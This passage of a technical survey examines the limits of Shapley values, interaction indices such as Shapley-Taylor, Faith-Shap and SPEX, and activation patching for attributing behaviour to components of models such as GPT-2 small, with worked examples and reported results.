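where gender g and department d are each 1 or −1, and average zero. The model admits an applicant if the score is above zero, which happens only when g and d have opposite signs. An applicant with g = 1 and d = 1 scores 0 and is rejected, but would score 2 and get in with the other gender. The average score is 0. Knowing either feature alone raises it to 1, and knowing both brings it back to 0. Each feature therefore adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, so both Shapley values are zero. In Möbius terms, each feature has a term of 1 and takes half of an interaction of −2.

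The same paper compares two models, x1 + x2 + x3 and x1 + 2·x2·x3. If the features are independent and average zero, every feature has a Shapley value of 1 at the input (1,1,1) under both models. But raising x2 from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the first model's output and 2 to the second's.

To flag such cases, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues compute a residual for each feature. They draw the sets of features as the corners of a cube, with an edge between sets that differ by one feature. They label each edge that adds feature i with i's contribution and every other edge with zero. If i contributes the same amount in every context, they can assign values to the corners so that the differences along the edges match all the labels. If not, they find the closest assignment by least squares, and the residual is what is left over. This assignment gives the full set a value equal to i's Shapley value, so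 the residual measures what the Shapley value leaves out. In the model x1 + 2·x2·x3, the residual is zero for x1 and non-zero for x2 and x3. It is also zero for x2 and x3 taken as a group, which shows that they interact only with each other.

They found a similar case in a small decision tree trained to predict from light and time of day whether an office is occupied. For one reading at hour 10, knowing only the light level raised the predicted probability from 0.24 to 0.40. If the hour was already known, adding the light level lowered it from 0.25 to 0.01. The Shapley value of light is the average of +0.16 and −0.24, or −0.04, which looks negligible. The residual reveals the interaction, but computing it requires the output for every set of features, and the authors put the practical limit at 20 to 30 features, which is too few for the heads of even a small transformer.

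Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues give a more extreme example of equal sharing. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same share of the output, whatever its value. With inputs of 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets a third. But adding 0.1 to the smallest input raises the output by 1, while adding 0.1 to the largest raises it by only 0.01.

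Shapley values can be defended as a fair way to divide a total among inputs when no order of joining has priority, since they were never meant to predict the effect of a change. By that standard, it is reasonable for the two inputs to an AND gate to share equally, because neither has a better claim. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues accept the mathematics but doubt that people who ask for explanations want a fair division. They borrow an example about beetles that grow long wings if the temperature is right and they carry at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, the natural explanation is the temperature, since neither mutation was necessary. Shapley values give the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. The ranking is sensible, but the 1/6 is not the effect of removing one mutation, which is zero.

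### Credit for irrelevant features

A feature can also receive credit for a prediction that it can't affect. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed.

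In their example, the output copies x2 when x1 is 1 and x3 when x1 is 0. For the input (1,0,1), the output is therefore 0. Fixing x1 and x2 guarantees this output, so x3 is irrelevant, but it has a Shapley value of 1/8. It gets this credit because, when x1 counts as absent, the calculation also averages over inputs with x1 = 0, where x3 does matter. For the input (1,1,1), x1 is relevant but has a Shapley value of zero, because its positive and negative contributions cancel.

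The ranking can also be wrong. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has a value of 0.17 and the three relevant ones have −0.12 each. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no variables. In 61.72% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on at least one input. This happened in about 10% of individual predictions, and an irrelevant feature came first in only 0.16%. These rates are for all possible functions, so they don't show how often the problem arises in trained models. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that the problem also occurs in models that predict numbers, including ones whose output can't change abruptly.

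One reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. The dummy property gives zero only to a feature that never changes v, and x3 does change v when x1 is absent, so the example breaks no axiom. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that advocates had promised more, namely that a feature without influence on the prediction gets zero. Both sides are right about the mathematics but disagree about whether "influence" means influence on this prediction or influence averaged over other inputs the model might have received.

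In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed, but they later narrowed that claim. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) instead blame the value function that SHAP uses and keep Shapley's formula. In their replacement, v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the switch example with input (1,0,1), v(S) is 1 only when S contains both x1 and x2, so they get 1/2 each and x3 gets zero. The new function fixes the relevance problem but still divides interactions equally, so it doesn't distinguish AND from OR. It can also be hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva had argued that, for some classes of model, a version that respects relevance probably has no efficient algorithm.

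### The impossibility theorem

Many users take a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature slightly would raise the output, and a zero attribution to mean that a small change in the feature would make no difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that neither inference is valid in general for any method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Here, a method is complete if its attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction on the reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

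A model with a single feature shows the problem. Let the actual input be 0 and the reference input be −1. Completeness then fixes the attribution at f(0) − f(−1), however f behaves between them. Suppose two models both output 0 at input 0 and −1 at input −1, but one is increasing at input 0 and the other is decreasing there. Both get an attribution of 1, so a user who sees only the attribution can't tell whether raising the feature slightly would raise or lower the output.

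The general theorem assumes that some reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes models that behave in a given way inside the neighbourhood and vary freely outside it. Moderately sized ReLU networks, which compute piecewise linear functions, satisfy the second assumption. Under these assumptions, any attribution is compatible with any local behaviour.

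Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a hypothesis test. The user wants to decide between two claims, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with it", using only the attributions. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Each has to hold for the least favourable model in the class. The theorem says that

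specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip scores 0.5 and 0.5, and always rejecting the first claim scores 0 and 1, so the attributions allow no better guarantee than guessing. When the neighbourhood is small enough, using the plain gradient at the input to test whether the output is sensitive to the feature scores 1 and 1.

This failure comes from comparing the input with a distant reference. It isn't another result of sharing interactions equally, because the single-feature example has none. The failure is consistent with a theorem of Enouen and Liu, which states that SHAP succeeds on every hypothesis exactly when the possible models have no interactions. They treat the Shapley value as a function of the input, and someone who has the whole function can read off its slope, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues give the user the values for only one input.

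### From the worst case to trained networks

The main objection to the theorem is that it describes the worst case, so a guarantee that fails for some possible model may still hold for most models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues reply with an average-case result. For a simple family of one-feature curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

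They also tested trained networks on eight datasets. Five were tables, covering wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. They used the attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They then checked these predictions against the actual change in output when they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range.

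SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. On some of the tables, gradients and two other methods that examine only the neighbourhood of the input did much better. On images every method performed close to chance, so completeness and linearity can't be the whole explanation. The image tests treated single pixels as features, and a single pixel may matter too little for any method to detect its effect. The table results are stronger evidence against SHAP and integrated gradients, because the success of other methods on some tables shows that the information was available.

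Real decisions can depend on this kind of inference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study in *Nature* by Liu and others, who used Shapley values to examine the eligibility criteria of cancer drug trials. Liu and others took values near zero to "correspond to eligibility criteria that had no effect on the hazard ratio", a measure that compares patients' survival. The theorem concerns features that take more than a few values, so it doesn't strictly apply to a criterion that a trial either uses or drops. But the admissions example shows that two on-or-off features can both have Shapley values of zero when changing either one would reverse the decision. A value near zero might mean that a criterion makes no difference, or that it helps alongside some criteria and hurts alongside others. Recomputing the hazard ratio without the criterion would show whether it makes a difference in a particular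 trial design.

The theorem does not apply to simple models. If a model is linear, the attributions do reveal how it responds to each feature. Enouen and Liu propose a practical check based on generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature and so have no interactions between features. If such a model can match the original's accuracy on a dataset, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that dataset. Additive models often match the original on tabular data, but Enouen and Liu report a large gap on a bird classification task and describe the gap for vision and language in general as extremely large.

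Users who can state exactly what they want to know can test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse one such test, which samples random points near an input to see whether small changes to a feature affect the output. It never reports an effect that doesn't exist, and it misses fewer real effects as the number of samples grows. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a change of 1% when a feature moves by up to 5%. By their formula, five queries detect such an effect in one feature with 92% probability. For ten features that may act together, such as the pixels of a watermark, the same test needs about 20,000 queries to exceed 90%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, because an effect may appear only when several of them change at once.

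## Can interactions be given scores of their own?

Shapley values hide interactions because they divide each one among its members. One remedy is to score groups of parts as well as single parts. The Möbius terms already do this, but there are 2^n of them for n parts, and each describes its group with everything else removed. An interaction index summarises them in fewer scores, often one for each part and one for each pair. An index that stops at pairs has no separate scores for interactions among three or more parts, and indices differ mainly in how they handle these larger interactions.

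### Averaging a pair over its contexts

Let T be a set of other parts that are present. The interaction of A and B in that context is

D(A,B | T) = v(T with both) − v(T with A) − v(T with B) + v(T).

When T is empty, D is the pair's Möbius term. The Shapley interaction index averages D over all contexts T, giving each size of T the same total weight. The Banzhaf interaction index weights every T equally, so most of its weight falls on contexts with about half of the other parts present.

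Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, list the equivalent rules in Möbius terms. The score of a group S adds up the terms I(T) for every T that contains S, each multiplied by a weight:

- Shapley interaction index: 1 / (|T| − |S| + 1)
- Banzhaf interaction index: (1/2)^(|T| − |S|)

Under both rules, a three-way interaction of 1 adds 1/2 to the score of each of its three pairs.

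Both indices satisfy a recursion rule. The score of A and B equals A's own score when B is always present, minus A's score when B is always absent. As a result, the indices are not efficient, meaning that their scores don't generally add up to v(all) − v(none). In the Shapley version, the single scores are ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to this total, so adding the pair scores generally gives a different sum. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, found that this lack of efficiency can exaggerate interactions or give them signs that look wrong.

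Averaging can also hide an interaction. Suppose the output is 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds, and 0 otherwise: A and B are both present, or C is present. Without C, the interaction of A and B is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. With C, it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. Both indices average these values and give the pair a score of zero, although A and B interact both with and without C.

### Making the scores add up

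Three other indices restore efficiency. Bordt and von Luxburg introduced the simplest, n-Shapley values, in 2023. Here n is the size of the largest group that gets a score. For n = 2, the method keeps the pair scores of the Shapley interaction index and subtracts half of each pair's score from each member's Shapley value. The corrected single scores no longer satisfy the recursion rule.

Dhamdhere and colleagues' own index, Shapley–Taylor, also has a maximum order k. Groups smaller than k keep their Möbius terms unchanged. Groups of exactly k parts get their own term plus an equal share of every larger term that contains them. With k = 2, the three pairs in a three-way interaction therefore share it equally, and single parts get none of it. The name comes from the Taylor series, which approximates a function by its derivatives at one point and puts the rest in a remainder. This index also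 drops the recursion axiom, replacing it with an interaction distribution axiom under which a larger interaction may affect only the scores at the top order.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from the question of how well a short list of scores can predict v. They choose the scores E(T), for groups of up to k parts, that minimise

the sum, over all sets S, of μ(S) × [v(S) − the sum of E(T) over the groups T inside S]².

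The weights μ(S) depend only on the size of S and are highest for very small and very large sets. They are infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the scores must match those two outputs exactly. With k = 1, the solution is the Shapley value, which makes it the best additive approximation to v under these weights. For larger k, Tsai and colleagues prove that no other index from this kind of regression satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency together. Giving all sets equal weight produces the Faith-Banzhaf index instead. It does not satisfy efficiency, but at the top order it satisfies a merging rule, under which two parts that always act as one get a merged score equal to the sum of their original scores.

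The table shows how each index scores a single three-way interaction of size 1 when it stops at pairs. The correct total is 1.

| Index | Each part | Each pair | Total | Property given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 | Efficiency |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2.25 | Efficiency |
| n-Shapley, n = 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | Recursion |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | Recursion |
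| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | Recursion |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1/4 | 1/2 | 0.75 | Efficiency and recursion |

Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values agree here but differ for larger interactions. A four-way interaction of 1 adds 3/10 to each pair under Faith-Shap and 1/3 under n-Shapley values.

These differences can change the sign of a score. Tsai and colleagues imagine eleven people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the result, and each pair subtracts 0.1 because its members may not cooperate. The full team contains 55 pairs, so it produces 11 − 5.5 = 5.5. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the numbers used to build the example. Shapley–Taylor gives each person zero, because nobody achieves anything alone, and must divide the 5.5 among the pairs. Each pair gets +0.1, which suggests that people help one another. If each pair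 subtracts 0.2 instead, the full team produces nothing and every Shapley–Taylor score is zero.

One advantage of Shapley–Taylor is that each score below the top order is exactly the effect of a group with everything else removed. This is useful if the model still works in that state, but with most attention heads ablated it often doesn't. Faith-Shap takes all contexts into account, but its scores are a compromise between them. Enouen and Liu extend their theorem about SHAP to Faith-Shap, showing that Faith-Shap of order k succeeds on every hypothesis exactly when the possible models have no interactions among more than k features.

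A gradient version, Integrated Hessians (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021), applies integrated gradients twice. The first pass computes the credit of feature i as a function of the input, and the second divides that credit among all the features. For f = x1x2, with the reference at (0,0) and the input at (1,1), the first pass gives x1 a credit of x1x2/2. The second splits this into 1/4 for x1 itself and 1/4 for its interaction with x2. The same split applies to x2, so the pair gets 1/2 in total and each feature keeps 1/4, even though changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. The method also needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so users have to smooth the network first.

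### Three-input parity

Pair scores are least informative when the only interaction involves three parts. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) analyze this case using parity, also called XOR. The input is three random bits, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. They replace a missing bit with a random one.

The average output is 1/2 whenever at least one bit is missing, whatever the values of the others, and it is 0 or 1 when all three bits are present. The single-bit and pairwise terms are therefore all zero, and the three-way term is 1/2 or −1/2, depending on the input.

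The Shapley interaction index assigns half of this to each pair, so every pair scores 1/4 or −1/4. n-Shapley values that stop at pairs give the same scores. A model with three pairwise interactions of 1/4 and no three-way interaction would also get the same pair scores. According to the theorem, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of zero, so a reader who sees only pair scores would conclude that the bits don't interact.

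The pairs score zero when the index also scores triples. The triple then scores 1/2 or −1/2, which describes the three-way effect exactly. If the indices stop at pairs, Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/6 or −1/6, and Faith-Shap gives each pair 1/4 or −1/4. The example is a good argument against relying on pair scores alone, but a weaker one against interaction indices in general, since scoring triples as well would solve the problem here.

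Aghilar and colleagues say the theorem describes an exact failure on one small example, with a perfect predictor and uniformly random replacement bits, and doesn't show that scores of this kind must always fail. They expect the same problem wherever all the interactions involve three or more parts and all smaller terms are zero, but other cases need separate analysis.

### Separate scores for uniqueness, redundancy and synergy

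Aghilar and colleagues propose giving each feature three numbers. They measure how much the model's prediction error falls when feature i joins a set of other features, and they look at three values of this gain: the smallest in any context, the gain when i is alone, and the largest in any context. Then

- uniqueness U = the smallest gain
- redundancy R = the gain alone − the smallest gain
- synergy S = the largest gain − the gain alone.

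The three scores add up to the largest gain. If we treat a rise in output as a fall in error, each part of the AND game has (U, R, S) = (0, 0, 1), each part of the OR game has (0, 1, 0), and each part of the sum game has (1/2, 0, 0), even though the three games have identical Shapley values. Because the scores use extremes instead of averages, a feature that is redundant in one context and synergistic in another has both R and S above zero.

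In the parity example, a bit reduces the error only when the other two are present, and then by 1/2, so each bit has the scores (0, 0, 1/2). These correctly show pure synergy, but not how many partners are involved, because each bit in two-bit parity also has (0, 0, 1/2). Aghilar and colleagues also define synergy and redundancy for pairs, as extremes over contexts. For three-bit parity, each of the three pairs has a synergy of 1/2, so the reader still has to infer that the three bits act together.

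The paper also reports that, in small networks trained on the parity task, its method recovered a signal up to 411 times as large as the one in the pair scores. For a single input, the theorem predicts a factor of only 2, with a synergy of 1/2 and a Shapley interaction score of 1/4. The factor in the experiments is probably larger because positive and negative pair scores cancel when averaged over inputs.

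Finding a feature's smallest and largest gains requires testing it in every context. The authors tested all 1,024 subsets of ten attention heads in GPT-2 small, but for chest X-rays divided into 196 patches, they could only test a sample of the subsets. Sampling may miss the context in which a feature helps least, so the estimated uniqueness can be too high. All three scores also depend on the values used to replace removed features.

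On 880 X-rays, removing the patches that the method ranked highest reduced the diagnosis score faster than removing those chosen by four other rankings, including a random one. The method was worse than a plain gradient at locating the disease. In 28.6% of cases, its highest-scoring point fell inside the area doctors had marked, compared with 43.3% for the gradient. The two tests measure different things, since a model may rely on parts of the image outside the marked area.

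### Finding a few interactions among many

Limiting the scores to pairs or triples shortens the list, but calculating them exactly still requires the model's output for every subset of features, so researchers have to estimate them for large inputs. Earlier benchmarks for interaction scores typically used no more than 20 features. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reached about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter.

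SPEX uses a Fourier transform of v. Each Fourier coefficient belongs to a group of parts and measures how the output depends on whether the number of group members present is odd or even. The method finds the large coefficients in three steps:

1. It runs the model on masked inputs in a pattern that adds the coefficients together in 256 bins. If few coefficients are large, most of them end up in a bin with no other large one.
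2. It repeats the runs with shifted masks. Each shift either reverses a coefficient's sign or leaves it alone, depending on which parts are in the group. The resulting sequence of signs identifies the group, and an error-correcting code allows for some noise.
3. It subtracts the coefficients it has identified from the other bins, which may reveal more, and repeats the process.

The number of model calls is about 3 × 256 × 5 × log2(n), where 3 is the number of independent binnings and 5 is a setting that roughly limits the size of the groups the method can identify. An input of 1,000 words therefore needs about 40,000 calls, which is far fewer than 2^1000 but still a lot to explain one output.

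Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, with the small language models DistilBERT and Llama-3.2-3B. To measure an explanation's faithfulness, they masked random sets of words or sentences in each input 10,000 times and checked how well the explanation predicted the model's output. SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than additive methods, including SHAP. On short inputs, Faith-Banzhaf scores that included larger groups were about as faithful, but their computing time grew rapidly with input length. In one 128-sentence example, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

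The gain over additive methods is direct evidence that interactions matter in these models. However, a random mask removes about half of the input, so the test mainly measures how the models respond to badly damaged text. SPEX also did better than additive methods on long inputs in a separate test, in which Kang and colleagues removed only the most influential features.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the interactions aren't sparse. If thousands of coefficients have similar sizes, many share each bin and the decoder can't separate them. Sparsity also depends on how the function is written. An AND of twenty words is a single Möbius term, but it has 2^20, or about a million, equally small Fourier coefficients. Only about one random mask in a million leaves all twenty words in place. An explanation could therefore predict the model's output almost perfectly on 10,000 random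 masks and still miss an interaction that determines the output on the full text.

The Fourier form has the advantage that small errors in v remain small in its coefficients. The Möbius transform can amplify them because each term adds and subtracts many measured values. Kang and colleagues report that noise made an earlier method from the same group, which looked for sparse Möbius terms, fail in practice. SPEX finds the Fourier coefficients and can then convert them into Möbius terms or Banzhaf interactions.

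### Fitting a cheap model first

A second way to reduce the number of model calls is to train a surrogate that takes less compute to run. The researcher runs the original model on a sample of masked inputs, trains the surrogate to predict the output from the mask, and calculates the surrogate's interactions. ProxySPEX, which Butler and colleagues published in 2025, uses decision trees as the surrogate and extracts their Fourier coefficients. Thies and colleagues point out that the extraction time grows as 4^d with tree depth d in the worst case, so ProxySPEX has to discard some detail. They also point out that its scores describe the surrogate and may be wrong wherever the surrogate differs from the model.

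Thies and colleagues address both problems with a method called ProxySHAP. Each leaf of a tree applies to masks that keep certain features and remove certain others, and such a rule has known Möbius terms. Adding up the leaves' contributions gives the exact Shapley or Banzhaf interactions of the trees without exponential computation. Two features can have a non-zero interaction score only if a single path in some tree tests both.

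An optional second step uses the same sample to estimate the interactions of the difference between the model and the surrogate, then adds them to the scores. With this correction, the scores become exact once the sample includes every subset. But the correction is noisy. For Shapley interactions of order k among n features, the bound on its variance grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of model calls. With 1,000 features, n^(k−1) is 1,000 for pairs and a million for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of calls is much larger than n^(k−1). Otherwise it can make the scores worse, and leaving it out means accepting the surrogate's bias.

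The researchers compared methods on 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the best regression method, often by several orders of magnitude, and it worked with more than 1,000 features. For inputs of up to 25 features, they found the correct answers by measuring the model's output on every subset of features. For larger tables, they explained tree-based models, whose interactions can be calculated exactly, but this may favour a tree-based surrogate. ProxySHAP's advantage also held for transformers and other models without trees.

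Thies and colleagues explained 200 image-caption pairs for CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. Each pair had about 60 to 72 parts, and they used between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls. They had no exact answers to compare with, so they judged the scores by how quickly the match changed when they added or removed the highest-ranked parts first. The uncorrected version did better than ProxySPEX and the original regression method for this task. The correction took about ten times as long and didn't help.

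These methods also work when the parts are attention heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, well within the number that SPEX and ProxySHAP can handle.

### Reading a list of interactions

A complete list of interactions quickly becomes too long to read. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a trade-off in which raising the maximum order mixes fewer large interactions into the scores but makes the explanation longer. Sparse methods help because they return only the interactions they find.

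Some short lists of interactions are easy to understand. For the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, while SPEX finds a joint effect of the two, which a reader recognises as a double negative. Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. Asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative four-way interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle.

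The score shows only that the four words together push the model towards the wrong answer. A person has to supply the reason. One could test that explanation by rewording the puzzle so that it no longer resembles the original and checking whether the model then answers correctly.

Larger lists are harder to use. One word may belong to several interactions with opposite signs, so no single interaction shows its overall effect. Kang and colleagues say that reading interactions by hand can be slow and that the best way to display them differs between text and images. Pairs are the easiest to display. Enouen and Liu note that a model made of one-feature and two-feature functions is still considered interpretable, because a heatmap can show each two-feature function. The heatmap shows the joint effect for every combination of the two features' values, while a score covers only the current input.

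A person may not need to read the whole list of interactions. MacLeod and colleagues suggest recording a model's interactions on inputs that people have checked thoroughly, then looking for new ones when the model is in use. A new interaction could be a warning that the model is producing its answers differently, even if nobody can yet say what the interaction means. They propose this as a research direction and don't test it.

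## What does patching one component or path measure?

Estimating interaction scores can take thousands of model runs per prompt. Most researchers who look for circuits use activation patching, which takes less compute. It changes one component at a time and gives each a single number. That number depends on the state of the rest of the model, and researchers use two different states.

### Noising and denoising

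Activation patching needs two prompts. On the IOI task, the clean prompt could be the sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt could replace the second "John" with "Alice", so that no name occurs twice. The procedure, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe it, has four steps:

1. Run the model on one prompt, the source, and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the other prompt, the destination, but overwrite the chosen component's activation with the saved one. All later components recompute their outputs.
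3. Compare the output with that of the destination prompt without the patch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each component of interest.

Noising copies a component's corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether its clean activation is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies the clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

As in the Colosseum example, both directions only detect components that respond to the difference between the prompts. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model continues with a number 88.1% of the time. When they replaced one head's activation with one from a noisy version of the prompt, the rate fell to 82.5%. When the replacement came from the same prompt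 with a different number, the rate was 88.0%. They suspect that the head helps the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number.

To apply patching to the three two-part games, let v(none) be the output of the corrupted run and v(both) the output of the clean run. Noising A then measures v(both) − v(B), and denoising A measures v(A) − v(none).

| Game | Noising A | Noising B | Denoising A | Denoising B | Noising minus denoising |
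|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Noising alone misses both parts of the OR game, and denoising alone misses both parts of the AND game. The last column is the interaction between A and B, counted as a gain from addition.

Components also depend on one another's outputs. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Noising the head, the neuron or either word prevents the circuit from producing "Prize". Denoising restores the answer only when applied to the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. A successful denoising experiment can therefore identify one stage of a circuit and miss the stages before it.

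### A component and its bypass

The two-part table also describes a full transformer if B stands for everything that reaches the later layers without passing through A. If A is an attention head, this bypass consists of the residual stream from earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses the bypass to derive what patching measures.

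Let h and h′ be the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and let r and r′ be the clean and corrupted contributions of its bypass. Later layers receive the sum of the two contributions and turn it into an output Φ. There are four possible runs:

| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass clean | Φ(r, h), the clean run | Φ(r, h′), the noised run |
| Bypass corrupted | Φ(r′, h), the denoised run | Φ(r′, h′), the corrupted run |

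Noising measures the difference across the top row, Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h′), and denoising measures the difference across the bottom row, Φ(r′, h) − Φ(r′, h′). Subtracting the second from the first gives

INT = Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h′) − Φ(r′, h) + Φ(r′, h′),

which is the usual pairwise interaction, here between the component and its bypass. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the noising result the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denoising result the pure indirect effect (PIE), so

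NIE = PIE + INT.

Denoising and noising can give very different results. For one of the heads that copy the right name in the IOI task, denoising gives 2.58 and noising gives 0.29.

Denoising, like noising, measures a component in a particular context, in this case the corrupted one. It doesn't isolate what the component really does, although the word "pure" may suggest that it does and that noising contaminates the result. The algebra is symmetric, and PIE = NIE − INT is an equally valid way to write it. In the AND game, denoising gives zero to a component that is necessary for the output.

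### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

These terms come from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. In patching, the cause is the change of prompt and the mediator is the component. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which works only in the presence of aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the drug and the aspirin form an AND gate.

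To find the indirect effect through aspirin, Pearl withholds the drug and gives the patient the aspirin that the drug would have led them to take. This corresponds to denoising. The patient doesn't recover, so the effect is zero. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele keeps the patient on the drug and compares recovery with and without the aspirin, which corresponds to noising and gives an effect of 1.

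Pearl and VanderWeele use "natural indirect effect" for different quantities, and VanderWeele calls Pearl's the pure indirect effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele because noising is more common in practice. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also say a noising experiment measures the natural indirect effect, but they use Pearl's definition and start from the clean prompt. A reader who sees the term therefore has to check which prompt supplied the unpatched activations.

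Pearl's theorem states that the total effect equals the indirect effect of introducing the cause minus the direct effect of taking it away, with no separate interaction term. For the patient, taking away the drug while keeping the aspirin changes the outcome by −1, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear model, taking away the cause has exactly the opposite effect to introducing it, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

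### When the interaction is small

The interaction depends on how far the two prompts move the component and its bypass, and on how curved the rest of the computation is. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in the bypass. Write the output as a function Ψ of the stream that the component adds to. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B,

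where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × the largest curvature of Ψ on that parallelogram.

Suppose the later layers square the sum of the component's and the bypass's contributions, and that switching from the corrupted to the clean prompt raises the component's contribution from 0 to 1 and the bypass's from 0 to 3. The output is 16 in the clean run, 9 in the noised run, 1 in the denoised run and 0 in the corrupted run. The noising effect is 16 − 9 = 7, the denoising effect is 1 − 0 = 1, and the interaction is the difference between them, 6. This equals the product of the two changes in contribution, 1 and 3, and the second derivative of the square, 2.

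The interaction is zero if either the component or its bypass is the same on both prompts, or if the later layers add the effects of the two. Similar prompts should also give small interactions. If δ_M and δ_B both shrink to a tenth, the bound shrinks to about a hundredth, while the component's own effect typically shrinks to about a tenth. Sharp curvature can still make the interaction large even when the prompts are similar. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved six heads from their clean activations to their corrupted ones, with the bypass fixed, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

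A patch can also leave no path around the patched states. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that copying a layer's states at every position from one prompt to an aligned prompt of the same length changes the output by exactly the total effect of switching prompts. Noising and denoising a whole layer therefore measure the same effect.

Patching part of a state, such as a single direction, can change the output by more than the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz study distributed alignment search, which learns a direction along which copying the state from another prompt makes the model give that prompt's answer. On film reviews, patching one learned direction in the final state of a small Qwen model moved the answer three times as far as switching the whole prompt. If interactions and other higher-order terms are negligible, the effects of perpendicular parts of the state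 add up to the total effect, so the rest of the state must have contributed about −2 times the total effect. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers instead trained the direction to match the total effect. The larger effect was therefore not evidence that the method had isolated the concept better.

### How well the two directions agree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by noising and by denoising, and compared the two rankings. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlations were:

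| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.996 |
| IOI, with the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (completing a date range) | 0.513 |
| IOI, with three unrelated names | 0.509 |

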